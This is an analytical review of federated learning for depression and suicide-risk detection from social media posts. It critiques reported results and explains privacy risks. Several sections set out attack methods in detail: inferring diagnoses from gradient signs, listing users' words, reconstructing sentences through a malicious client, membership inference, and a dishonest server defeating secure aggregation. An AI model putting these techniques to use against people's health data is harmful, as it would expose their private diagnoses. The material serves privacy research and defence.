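| Model | Centralized | Federated averaging, 10% of clients | Best of 12 federated settings | Worst of 12 |
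|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.67 | 59.39 | 69.06 | 54.90 |
| MentalBERT | 76.74 | 76.85 | 77.08 | 68.87 |
| MentalLongformer | 85.63 | 83.16 | 83.16 | 59.84 |
| BERT | 78.86 | 73.93 | 77.57 | 59.85 |
| RoBERTa | 79.03 | 75.00 | 76.83 | 63.38 |
| DistilBERT | 76.76 | 74.25 | 77.42 | 74.12 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 79.47 | 72.98 | 79.73 | 67.74 |

The paper's main comparison is between each model's single centralized score and its best federated score. Taking the best of 12 noisy results makes federated training look better than it is, and a real project could not try all 12 settings on its test users before choosing one. Of the 84 federated results for depression, 79 are below the same model's centralized score.

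The claim that there is no statistically significant difference has the same weakness. It comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the seven differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour one side. For the best federated scores, the test gives p = 0.22. Comparing all seven models under any one of the 12 settings instead gives p = 0.031 or p = 0.016, always in favour of centralized training. With seven models, p cannot go below 0.016, so the test has little power to detect a difference unless nearly every model agrees. None of these p-values is very reliable, because the models share the same training and test users, but they don't support the idea that federated training performs as well as centralized training.

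A fairer estimate is a loss of about three points. Averaged over the six language models and four client fractions, macro F1 was 76.4 with federated averaging, 76.1 with FedProx and 72.7 with FedOpt, compared with 79.4 for centralized training. FedOpt was also erratic. With it, MentalLongformer scored 82.75 with 70% of clients but 59.84 with 50%. For logistic regression, however, FedOpt raised the average from 57 to 68, possibly because its rescaling made up for the clients' very small step size, which suited language models.

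A three-point difference may matter less than the choice of model. MentalLongformer beat the next-best centralized model by six points, probably because it can process much longer passages. The average depressed user in these data wrote more than 6,000 words, while BERT can process only a few hundred at a time.

For suicide risk, some models appeared to improve under federated training. MentalBERT gained 4.1 points in the main comparison, but most of that gain disappears with repeated runs. Its single centralized run scored about 80.0, while five centralized runs with different random seeds averaged 82.7. With federated averaging and 70% of clients, BERT scored 82.8 in a single run but averaged only 67.0 over five, compared with 81.1 for five centralized runs. This 16-point drop suggests that the variation is too high to rely on single runs, at least for this smaller dataset, although Abdelkadir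 and colleagues consider it low enough to support their single-run results.

They also describe federated training as data-efficient, because a client fraction of 10% often did as well as larger ones. But the server draws a new 10% each round, so a given user's chance of taking part at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% over 10 rounds and 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997% over 100. Most 100-round runs would therefore include every user. Training may have ended sooner, because the researchers used early stopping, which halts training when the validation score stops improving. They set it to 5 but don't specify whether that means five rounds or five passes on a client. If it means rounds, training could have ended after reaching only some users, although even six rounds would reach 47% of them. If it means passes on a client, all 100 rounds ran and the model used practically all the data.

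A small client fraction reduces traffic per round, which matters if the clients are phones, but it doesn't necessarily reduce computing. Over 100 rounds, a user would take part about ten times, with up to 50 passes each time. That is up to 500 passes, compared with at most 50 in centralized training. All these scores are without differential privacy, which lowered them much further.

The scoring method can also affect how federated and centralized training compare. *Does Locality Cost in Polish Medical Text Classification?* (2026) made a comparison similar to *FedMental*'s, though not a close equivalent, on a clinical text benchmark with many duplicate records. When every record counted, federated training had a macro F1 of 0.883 and centralized training 0.869. After the researchers controlled for duplicates, the scores were 0.891 and 0.884, which halved federated training's lead. Both gaps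 are small enough to be chance.

### One language per client

Differences between languages can do more damage. Khalil, Tawfik and Spruit (2024), in *Federated learning for privacy-preserving depression detection with multilingual language models*, simulated five health facilities, each with social media posts in its own language. Arabic and Russian had 10,000 posts each, Spanish had 2,000, and English and Korean had 1,000 each. Half the posts in each language counted as depressed. The facilities trained for ten rounds, going through their posts once per round, and the researchers ran each experiment three times.

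The table shows results for TwHIN-BERT, a multilingual model already trained on seven billion posts from X. The scores are AUC (also called AUROC) percentages. In the "mixed" column, each client had a random share of all five languages.

| Language | Trained alone | Centralized | Federated, mixed | Federated, one language per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 68.3 |
| Arabic | 97.2 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 97.0 |
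| Russian | 98.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| Spanish | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| Korean | 98.5 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Average | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 88.3 |

The English client scored 15 points lower when it joined the other four clients than when it trained alone on its own 1,000 posts. The Korean client lost almost as much. Arabic and Russian posts made up 83% of the data, so those two clients' models got 83% of the weight in the average, while the English client's model got about 4%. A server that also discards unusual updates to guard against manipulation could end up excluding such a client altogether.

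Khalil and colleagues then gave each client the same number of posts, about 800, which meant discarding most of the data. With federated averaging, the English score still rose to 81.0, while Arabic, which had lost most of its posts, fell to 89.7. The average across languages was 91.8 with federated averaging, 92.9 with FedProx and 93.3 with FedAvgM, compared with 93.5 for centralized training on the same reduced data.

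Federated training suffered less when clients had different shares of depressed posts than when they had different numbers of posts. With equal numbers of posts but different shares of depressed ones, federated averaging scored 92.6 and centralized training 94.1. With different numbers of posts but balanced labels, the scores were 88.5 and 94.6. FedProx and FedAvgM narrowed this second gap by less than a point, probably because neither changes how much weight each client gets in the average. Giving every language equal weight would be an obvious thing to try, though it would somewhat worsen results for the larger clients.

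We can't learn much from this experiment about the benefits of joining, because each language did about as well alone as with centralized training. According to Khalil and colleagues, most of the datasets came from keyword searches, so a model could score well by learning the keywords of one language. A clinic with only 50 posts, or with labels that depend on more than keywords, might benefit more from other people's data. The English and Korean test sets also had only about 200 posts each, but their small size can't explain a loss of 15 points.

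### Different labels and different tasks

In *Exploring Federated Learning to Trace Depression in Social Media with Language Models*, Vasconcelos, Drummond and colleagues (2023) varied the share of depressed posts among five clients. They used Reddit data from eRisk, a series of competitions on detecting health risks early. Each post's label was based on its author's score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. Such a score is better evidence than a stated diagnosis. They divided the posts in three ways, from nearly equal class shares to shares as different as possible, and kept all of a user's posts on one client.

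BERT's accuracy was 0.619 with centralized training and between 0.576 and 0.629 with federated training. The lowest score came from the most even division of the data among clients, and the researchers conclude that differences between clients had little effect on the results. But 75.4% of the test posts were in the depressed class. A program that labeled every post "depressed" would have an accuracy of 0.754, well above every model's, and an F1 score of 0.86 for the depressed class, compared with at most 0.756 for the models. When a model labeled a post "depressed", the label was correct about 75% of the time, no more often than for a post picked at random.

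The models learned almost nothing that carried over to new users, so uneven labels could not make them much worse. It is also unclear which aggregation rule the study tested, because it names FedOpt but describes a different method of the same name that compresses and encrypts gradients.

Clients can also have different tasks. In *FedMentor*, Sarwar and Roy Dipta (2025) trained language models on three mental health datasets, one per client. One dataset covers stress, one feelings of not belonging and of being a burden, and one several aspects of wellness. The clients shared a single LoRA adapter, and the researchers measured how closely the model's written answers matched reference answers.

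On the stress data, the gap between centralized and federated models depends heavily on the measure. ROUGE-L, which looks for the same words in the same order, was between 8.8 and 13.3 for three centrally trained models that received a few examples in the prompt, but between 3.1 and 4.1 for their federated versions, even without privacy noise. BERTScore, which compares meaning, fell only from 84–86 to about 82. Sarwar and Roy Dipta describe the federated scores as close to the centralized ones on both measures, but that is not true of ROUGE-L. They adjust the privacy noise to each dataset, but this is not personalisation because every client still gets the same model.

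### Personalised models

If no single model suits everyone, each client can keep part of the model to itself. In the simplest version, a client takes the finished shared model and trains it a little further on its own posts. Other methods keep a private part throughout training. *Personalized Federated Fine-tuning for Heterogeneous Data* (2025), for example, gives each client two LoRA adapters:

W = W₀ + B × A + Bᵢ × Aᵢ

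All clients share the adapter B × A, and each client i also has a private adapter, Bᵢ × Aᵢ. In the paper's tests on general text classification, the shared adapter had rank 8 and the private one rank 2. For BERT, with two adapted matrices per layer, a private adapter of rank 2 would take up about 0.3 MB and never leave the device.

*FLAME* (2026) describes several alternatives. One mixes the outputs of a global and a local adapter when the model classifies a text. Another freezes an adapter that represents all the other clients, trains a private one alongside it, and learns how much to rely on each. A third groups similar clients. In *Breaking the Structural Identity*, clients share the directions of change, but each client sets how far to go in each direction.

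Any of these might protect a clinic with English posts among much larger Arabic and Russian clients from the loss that Khalil and colleagues found, but there is little direct evidence on health posts. Khalil and colleagues report that in Liu's study of English and Chinese posts, a personalised method that mixes a local model with the global one had the best AUC, ahead of FedProx and FedAvgM. The study did not report results separately for each language, so it is unclear who benefited. Abdelkadir and colleagues list personalised models as future work.

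Personalisation makes much less sense when each client is one user with one label, because the private part of the model would just learn to repeat that label. If a user was labelled depressed at the start, the personalised model would keep predicting "depressed" after they recovered, and a control user's model would miss a first episode. The model needs examples from both good and bad periods to learn what is unusual for a particular user.

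Mood tracking can supply such examples, since a person's mood changes from day to day. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026) tested a personalised method, FedFAP, on people in several countries. FedFAP reached an AUROC of 0.744 and outperformed both centralised training and earlier personalised methods. But it used phone sensor data, which is much more regular than social media posts, especially if people post less when they feel worst.

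Private parts also take computing time and memory. *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?* (Yüksel, Yılmazer Metin and Dikbıyık, 2026) compared six levels of personalisation, from none to retraining the whole model, on images and heart recordings. Each level's score was its macro F1 minus a penalty for the resources it used. With a moderate penalty, the shared model alone was best for 55% of clients with heart recordings, and one of the three deepest levels was best for only 13%. Using the single best level for everyone scored within 6.5% of choosing a level for each client, on average over all the penalties and datasets. These figures depend on how resource use was weighted, and they come from simulations of only five rounds of shared training. A group of clinics could still reasonably start with a small private part of the same size for everyone, and compare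 it at each clinic with a model trained on that clinic's posts alone.

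## What updates and trained models reveal about people

Federated learning leaves people's posts where they are, but the updates that clients send can reveal a user's diagnosis, the words they wrote and sometimes whole sentences. The finished model can also reveal whose posts it was trained on, even to someone who had no part in the training.

### The label

The label is the easiest thing to recover. A classifier's last layer calculates a score z for each class, and each score includes a bias, a trained number that the model adds regardless of the text. The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

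p_c = e^(z_c) / (sum of e^(z_k) over all classes k)

The loss is −log p for the true class, which works out as

loss = −z_true + log(sum of e^(z_k) over all classes k)

Raising the bias of class c raises z_c by the same amount. The second term then grows at the rate p_c. The first term falls at the rate 1 if c is the true class, and otherwise stays the same. This gives

gradient on the bias of class c = p_c − y_c

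where y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for any other. The gradient is just the predicted probability minus the true label. Suppose the model gives a user's post a probability of 0.6 for "control" and 0.4 for "depressed":

| | Control bias | Depressed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gradient if the user is labelled depressed | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 |
| Gradient if the user is a control | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 |

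A depressed user's phone sends the gradient (0.6, −0.6) and a control user's phone sends (−0.4, 0.4), so the server can tell them apart by the signs alone. If the phones send updates instead of gradients, the signs are reversed, because training moves each weight against its gradient, but the server can tell the users apart just as easily.

More local training doesn't hide the label. Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so if all the posts on a phone are labelled "depressed", every training step pushes the depressed bias further up. Abdelkadir and colleagues simulated a design with one user per client. In a real deployment of that design, individual updates would reveal every participant's label to a server with access to them.

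A client with mixed labels reveals less. Its average gradient on the bias term for the "depressed" label is the average predicted probability minus the share of its posts with that label. If a clinic sends 0.1 and the server knows that the model currently predicts about 0.4 for most posts, the server can infer that the clinic's share is about 0.3, but this doesn't reveal any one patient's label.

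Leaving out the biases wouldn't help much. The gradient on the output weights is the same difference multiplied by h, the list of numbers that the model calculates from the post and feeds into its last layer. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) derives this for language models that predict the next word, and it applies equally to a classifier with two classes. The server can run the shared model on posts of its own to see what h usually looks like, and then work out the sign of the difference.

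### The words

A language model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. When it processes a post, it looks up only the rows for the tokens in that post. If no post on a client contains "lithium", changing the row for "lithium" can't change the loss, so the gradient of that row is exactly zero. If a post does contain it, the gradient is the sum of contributions from each occurrence, which is almost never zero. The server can therefore list the non-zero rows to learn which tokens the client's posts contain, though not their order. Extra local training steps don't hide this information, because an unused row has a zero gradient in every step.

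Most of that vocabulary is harmless, but a list that includes a psychiatric drug, a small town and an unusual job could identify someone.

Simple models can leak even more. In logistic regression, the gradient on a word's weight is (p − y) multiplied by the number of times the word occurs. If the depressed user in the table wrote "tired" twice in one post, the gradient for "tired" is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2. Dividing this by the bias gradient, −0.6, recovers the word count, 2. With several posts, the gradient combines the counts from all of them, but words the user never wrote still have a gradient of zero.

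Combining several clients' updates hides who wrote which word, but the combined update still reveals which words were used. Shrikanth and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 128 sentences held by four clients. They recovered 866 of the 921 distinct tokens from the combined gradient, with no false positives.

The leak disappears if the embeddings are frozen, because the client then sends no gradients for them. LoRA usually prevents it too, since the adapters normally sit in other layers. Tied weights, where a model uses the same table to read and predict words, only make the list less accurate. The model predicts a word by giving every word in the vocabulary a probability, so every row gets some gradient. For GPT-2, which has tied weights, Shrikanth and colleagues kept the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients. These included 875 of the 906 true tokens, but about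 four in five were wrong. Tied weights are standard in the small models that people are likely to train on phones, but they make the list less accurate only when the model is trained to predict words. A depression classifier built on BERT normally drops the word-predicting part, so the rows for words absent from the client's text still have zero gradients.

Even an update without embeddings can reveal something about a user, because zeros in it can show which models the phone didn't change. One version of FedTherapist has separate models for different situations. Shin and colleagues point out that a user whose phone changes only the "home" model has probably stayed at home most of the time, which may itself be a symptom. They suggest secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server.

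### Whole sentences

Recovering whole sentences takes more work. In gradient inversion, an attacker who has the shared model and a client's gradient makes up a text, calculates the gradient it would have produced, and keeps changing the text to bring the two gradients closer together. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) gives the general form:

find the text that minimises distance(gradient of made-up text, observed gradient)

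Gradient inversion worked on images before it worked on text, because it relies on small adjustments that can be made to pixels but not to words. Attacks on text instead adjust embeddings, then replace each one with the nearest real word. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), an early image attack called DLG also recovered part of BERT's training text, but this approach depends heavily on the initial guess.

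Shrikanth and colleagues describe two later attacks that rely less on guessing. In *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2022) first read off the list of words and then had a language model search for a plausible order. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient in the first attention layer, which is a sum with one term per token, each built from that token's input vector. If a batch has 100 tokens and the vectors have 768 numbers each, the terms cover only a 100-dimensional slice of a 768-dimensional space. DAGER tests which words have vectors inside the slice and assembles sentences from them. It recovered batches of up to 128 sentences almost exactly. Once the number of tokens approaches 768, though, the slice fills the space and every word passes the test.

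People whose posting histories are far longer than this 768-token limit are still exposed, because the label and the word list leak no matter how much someone writes. Newer attacks have also raised the limit. *SOMP* (2026) reports better reconstruction than earlier attacks, especially with long texts and large batches.

Shrikanth and colleagues went furthest past the limit, and their attacker is another client, not the server. The attack works like this:

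1. The attacking client receives the shared model before and after a round, and calculates the average gradient from the difference. It subtracts its own contribution, which leaves the average for the other clients.
2. It reads off the list of tokens.
3. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, one word at a time. A language model favours fluent sentences, and the gradients on the output layer indicate which words followed which beginnings.
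4. It calculates the gradient that each candidate would have produced and checks whether the same multiple of it fits the observed gradient at several different words. Only real training sentences tend to pass.
5. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and starts again with what remains, where fainter sentences are now easier to find.

The attack recovered 100 of 128 movie-review sentences word for word, with no false ones, when four clients each held 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens. The first pass found 51 of them, and repeated subtraction found the other 49. With sentences from medical papers, it recovered 117 of 128. The attack gets much weaker as more text goes into the average. With 512 sentences, it recovered 42 from movie reviews and 76 from medical papers. Recovery of emails was perfect up to 48 tokens, but at 96 tokens a third of the sentences the attack accepted were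 wrong.

Clipping the gradients had no effect on the attack. Changing the number of local steps and the step size, in 20 combinations, had no effect either. This second result may be because several small steps on the same text add up to roughly a multiple of the first gradient, so it is less certain that the attack would survive the 50 local passes that some health simulations use. Random noise stopped the attack, even at the lowest level tested. Differential privacy also adds noise, in amounts that give a mathematical guarantee. The attack also failed when the server applied the average update with Adam, a form of FedOpt. In the first round, Adam reduces the update to little more than its signs. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for Adam might still work. The choice of server optimizer also offers no protection from the server itself, which receives the updates before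 the optimizer changes them.

For health classifiers, the attack is mostly a warning, because it needs a model that predicts the next word and has all its weights trained. A depression classifier gives one answer per post, so it lacks the output-layer gradients that link each word to the words before it. Without those gradients, the attack's recovery fell from 100 sentences to none. The attack is more relevant to a group of clinics that continue a language model's general training on patients' posts. MentalBERT was trained this way on Reddit posts, though centrally. The attack also works best on a particular family of models. A reduced version for GPT-2 accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, and 38 of them were exactly right.

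LoRA doesn't prevent inversion either. For a single token with internal representation x, every row of the gradient on A is a multiple of x. In the first step this gradient is zero, because B normally starts at zero. With more tokens, each row is a sum of such multiples, as in full training. *MineGrad* (2026) attacks LoRA updates and gives an example in which the attacker recovered two users' 16-token texts in full from their combined gradient. One text was about exercise and a 1,200-calorie diet, and the recovered version included the original spelling mistakes. The example shows that recovery from LoRA updates is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

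Shin and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a small classifier, partly for privacy. This removes most of these routes, but the classifier's gradients can still reveal its input, which is an embedding of the user's text. When a gradient comes from a single text, dividing the gradient on the first layer's weights by the gradient on its biases gives this embedding exactly. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might then be able to reconstruct the text from it.

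A system may still be unsafe even if existing attacks fail on it. *TIGER* (2026) points out that small numerical disturbances can upset the filtering steps in some attacks, so their failures may understate the real risk. In the tests by Shrikanth and colleagues, DAGER, SOMP and the method by Gupta and colleagues recovered no exact sentences. This was partly because the test required every word to be right, and DAGER cannot recover the last word of a sentence when the model is learning to predict the next word. A recovered sentence about an overdose exposes the person who wrote it almost as much without its last word.

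### Who was in the training data

A finished model can leak information about people even if nobody ever sees the updates. Membership inference is an attack that works out whether a given text was in the training data. The attacker must already have the text, for example by copying it from a public account, so the attack reveals only whether the text was used for training. That alone can be sensitive. Suppose a clinic asks patients with depression to donate their public posts, and later offers a classifier trained on them as an online service. An employer could submit an applicant's posts to the service and learn that the applicant was probably in the study, even if the posts were about something unrelated to health, such as football.

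If the study also had healthy controls, membership alone would not reveal a person's diagnosis. But the attack tests a text together with a label, and a model tends to be overconfident about the label it was trained on, so comparing the scores for "depressed" and "control" could suggest which group the person was in.

The attack works because models are often more confident about texts they were trained on. Confidence alone is a poor clue, since any decent model is confident about an obvious post. A likelihood-ratio attack therefore compares the target model with a reference model, which the attacker trains on similar texts from elsewhere:

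score = log(target's probability for the label) − log(reference's probability for the label)

If the target model gives a post a probability of 0.95 for "depressed" and the reference model gives it 0.50, the post's score is 0.64. If the probabilities for a second post are 0.60 and 0.55, its score is 0.09. The first post is much more likely to have been in the training data.

In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) narrowed the attack to the texts that a third model, trained on separate data, was least able to label correctly. The target and comparison models will both be confident about an easy text, so it reveals little about whether the target was trained on it. If the target is confident about a text that comparable models are unsure about, it has probably memorised the label.

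Hughes and colleagues tested the attack on several kinds of classifier that screen chatbot conversations, including one that flags users who may need emotional support. Its training data included therapy transcripts and conversations in which crowdworkers described a problem to a trained supporter, with ordinary chatbot conversations for contrast. They report that the attack identified 19% of the flagged training conversations at a 5% false-positive rate, 3.5 times as many as earlier methods.

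It is unclear how much of this comes from the filter. The paper's appendix lists 18.9% for the ordinary likelihood-ratio attack on a classifier of this kind without filtering. The "3.5 times" may be a comparison with a much weaker attack, since 19% divided by 3.5 is about 5.4%, close to the 5% that random guessing would find. The 19% is better supported, because both attacks give roughly that result.

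The risk from an attack that detects 19% of training texts depends on what the attacker knows beforehand. At a 5% false-positive rate, the attack also wrongly flags 5% of the texts that were not in the training data. If half of 1,000 candidate texts were in the training data, the attack flags 95 texts correctly and 25 wrongly, so 79% of the flags are right. If only 10 were in it, about 4% of the flags are right. The attack is therefore much more useful for confirming a suspicion about a few people than for searching a whole platform.

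Hughes and colleagues also attacked a depression classifier. They used posts from r/depression as the depressed class and posts from four forums, on OCD, ADHD, PTSD and Asperger's, as controls. They trained LoRA adapters for two Llama models on 2,000 posts at a time. The AUC in the table measures how well the attack ranks training posts above other posts.

| Attack on the r/depression classifier | AUC | Training posts found at 5% false positives |
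|---|---|---|
| Target's confidence only | 0.51 | about 5% |
| Likelihood ratio, smaller model | 0.606 | 14.0% |
| Likelihood ratio, larger model | 0.652 | 16.5% |
| Likelihood ratio, hardest posts only, both models | 0.867 | 37.5% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks because it comes from only 20 posts per label, so a 5% false-positive rate amounts to one or two posts. Two different models also produced the same AUC to three decimals, which is a little odd, and the 37.5% applies only to the hardest posts. The results for the ordinary likelihood-ratio attack are more reliable, and they still mean that an attacker could identify about one training post in seven.

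If the pattern holds, the risk falls mostly on people whose posts don't fit their label, such as a depressed person who writes cheerfully. Membership in the training data would also reveal the most about these people. Filtering them out beforehand doesn't look promising, because Hughes and colleagues found no significant difference between the embeddings of the hard texts and those of the rest.

Training choices also affect how much a model reveals about its training texts. On single chatbot prompts, the ordinary likelihood-ratio attack found 14–17% of the training texts when the Llama models used LoRA, but 44–49% when all their weights were trained. Developers often duplicate examples of a rare class to balance the data, and doubling them raised the attack AUC on the hardest texts by 0.11 on average. Adding paraphrases instead lowered it by 0.08, and the models' accuracy still improved.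 Paraphrasing looks like an easy precaution for depression data, as long as the paraphrases keep the details that matter to the label.

As a defence for models already in use, Hughes and colleagues added random noise to the classifier's scores before it turned them into probabilities. Small amounts of noise lowered the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 points and cost less than a point of accuracy. With more noise, the attack's AUC against the smallest Llama model fell from 0.87 to 0.70, which is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

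The defence also assumes that attackers can only send texts to a service and read the answers. Even then, if the service adds fresh noise to each answer, someone can submit the same post a hundred times and average out the noise. If the developers publish the weights, anyone can run the model without the noise. In federated learning every client has the weights, so this defence does nothing against other participants. Adding noise during training would also protect the weights, but this is the approach used in differential privacy, which the study did not test. The study also used small training sets, and a model trained on far more data might memorise less of each post.

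### When a model counts as anonymous

These leaks have legal consequences in Europe, because the GDPR applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. The GDPR doesn't restrict sharing a trained classifier that counts as anonymous. Otherwise, sharing the classifier means sharing personal data, probably health data, about the people who wrote the posts.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this at the request of the Irish authority. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the answer is that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person in the training data:

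- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident

The assessment has to consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, along with their cost and the available technology.

This is a demanding test for a health classifier because it covers every person. A low average risk isn't enough if a few unusual posts remain exposed, as Hughes and colleagues found they did. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks that developers should test against, but adds that passing such a test is evidence of resistance only to that attack. The EDPB also treats a public model differently from an internal one that only employees can use. A model trained on thousands of strangers' phones seems closer to a public one, since every participant receives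 the weights. Measures that change only a model's answers, like the noise that Hughes and colleagues added, may do nothing against direct extraction.

Differential privacy helps support a developer's claim that a model is anonymous, although no single measure is decisive. Developers also have to document their measures. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability rule. A model that really is anonymous falls outside the GDPR even if its developer collected the training posts unlawfully, though the unlawful collection remains a breach.

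The opinion covers trained models, not the updates that clients send during training, but it does point out that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. By that reasoning, if the signs of an update from a known phone disclose a diagnosis, the update is very likely personal data, and the server operator can't avoid the GDPR by never collecting the posts.

The test rests on the GDPR's definition of personal data, so it would change if the Digital Omnibus narrowed that definition. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the narrower definition in a joint opinion. White reports that the member states also rejected it and want to add standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace people's names. On 19 November 2026, a coalition that includes the French human rights league (LDH) was still urging lawmakers not to give up citizens'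 rights for the sake of simpler rules, in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*.

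## Secure aggregation and other ways to train together

Most of the leaks through updates depend on the server seeing each client's update separately, but federated averaging needs only the sum. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only that sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential version for phones, which often lose their connection and can usually reach each other only through the server.

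### Masks that cancel out

Before sending anything, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose Farah, Gus and Hana have updates of 5, 2 and 8. Farah and Gus agree on a mask of 30, Farah and Hana on 12, and Gus and Hana on 47. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 115 becomes 15 and −51 becomes 49.

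| User | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 5 | +30 +12 | 47 |
| Gus | 2 | −30 +47 | 19 |
| Hana | 8 | −12 −47 | 49 |

The server adds 47, 19 and 49 and gets 115, which wraps around to 15. This is the sum of 5, 2 and 8, because every mask was added once and subtracted once. Farah's 47 alone reveals nothing about her 5, since the right masks could have turned any update into 47.

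A real update has hundreds of thousands of numbers, many of them negative or fractional, so clients first scale and round them to whole numbers. Each pair of clients then agrees on a short seed, and both expand it into the same long mask with a pseudorandom generator, because exchanging full-length masks would take far too much traffic. They agree on the seed by exchanging public keys through the server, which can't work out the seed from those keys. To get an average weighted by number of posts, each client multiplies its update by its number of posts and sends that number under a mask too.

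### Clients that drop out

Suppose Hana's phone loses its connection before it sends its number. The server has 47 + 19 = 66, although Farah's and Gus's updates add up to only 7. The other 59 comes from the masks they share with Hana, which no longer cancel. To allow for this, every phone splits its secret key into shares beforehand and gives one to each of the other phones. Rebuilding a key takes a set number of shares, and fewer reveal nothing about it. Farah's and Gus's phones send the server their shares of Hana's key, and the server recalculates her masks and removes them.

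This would expose Hana if her phone was only slow. Her 49 could arrive after the server had rebuilt her masks, and the server could then work out her 8. A dishonest server could also pretend that she had dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each phone add a personal mask as well. If Hana's is 21, she sends 70, and if the server removes the masks she shares with the others, it is left with 29. For each user, the other phones will help the server remove either the shared masks or the personal one, but never both. They also sign the list of users whose numbers arrived, so that the server can't give different phones different lists.

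If the server might be working with some of the clients, the threshold has to be above two-thirds. A round with 500 phones then fails if more than 166 drop out.

Secure aggregation adds a moderate amount of traffic. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that with 1,024 users and about a million numbers per update, each phone transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. Dropouts greatly increase the server's computing time. In their prototype, with 500 clients and 100,000 numbers per update, the server took 2 seconds if nobody dropped out, 62 seconds if 10% did and 143 seconds if 30% did. The LoRA adapter described earlier for BERT has about 295,000 numbers, so aggregating its updates would take roughly three times as long on the same workstation. Phones also have to set up their keys again in each round. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) proposes doing this only once.

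The basic protocol doesn't fit the asynchronous training that Li and colleagues tested on Weibo posts. In that setup, the server changes the model after each client's reply, so it has to see that client's update.

*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) simulated secure aggregation on brain recordings with 10, 40 and 70 clients. Training still worked, but the paper lacks complete accuracy figures for training without secure aggregation, so it provides little evidence on whether the method changed accuracy. In theory, accuracy should barely change, because only rounding affects the sum. For health-related social posts, secure aggregation is still mostly a suggestion. Shin and colleagues recommended it for FedTherapist, while clients in Abdelkadir and colleagues' simulations send their updates directly to the server.

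### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation does not protect against attacks that work on the sum. In the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, one client needs only the sum to recover other clients' sentences. *SOMP* also works on combined gradients, using the structure that the model's attention heads leave in the sum to help separate the texts.

A sum over a small group can also reveal labels. Suppose ten phones take part in a round, each with one user's label, and the model currently gives every user a 0.4 probability of depression. If each phone sends one gradient, the gradients on the "depressed" bias add up to 4 minus the number of depressed users. A sum of 3 means one of the ten is depressed, without revealing who. If the sum is 4, none of them is depressed, so the server knows all ten labels. If one user in twenty is depressed, a sum of 4 would occur in most rounds.

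With only two clients, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) point out in *HE-OFT* that in a larger group, all the clients but one can together work out the remaining client's update in the same way. This is a greater risk for a project with three clinics than for one with 500 phones.

Training without a central server has a similar problem if participants combine their updates in overlapping groups, because subtracting one group's sum from another's can isolate one participant's update. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) attacked secure aggregation in this kind of decentralised training and tried to recover short social media posts. In its examples, the attack recovered "Where are all the banana slugs?" word for word. It recovered other posts in garbled but recognisable form, and some versions of a post about being tired and looking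 for company the next day omitted the tiredness.

A dishonest server can isolate one user's gradient in a group of any size. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that it only has to send the target the real model and everyone else a model with weights chosen so that training produces a gradient of zero. The protocol still adds the gradients correctly, but the total is the target's gradient. In a less conspicuous version, the server changes the models so that a few weights get a non-zero gradient only if the target's data have a certain property, such as containing a particular text. Clients could protect themselves by mixing a fingerprint of the model they received into their masks. If two clients had different models, their masks would not cancel, and the server would get a meaningless number.

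Bonawitz and colleagues warn that the server could also fake every other client in a user's group and so collect all of that user's key shares. To protect against this, they use a register that ties each client's identity to a key, so users have to trust whoever runs the register.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. For example, if three clients encrypt 5, 2 and 8, the server can add the encrypted numbers, and the result decrypts to 15. If all clients share a decryption key, one of them can work with the server to read everyone's updates. Multiparty schemes therefore split the key among the clients, so nobody can decrypt anything unless enough of them cooperate.

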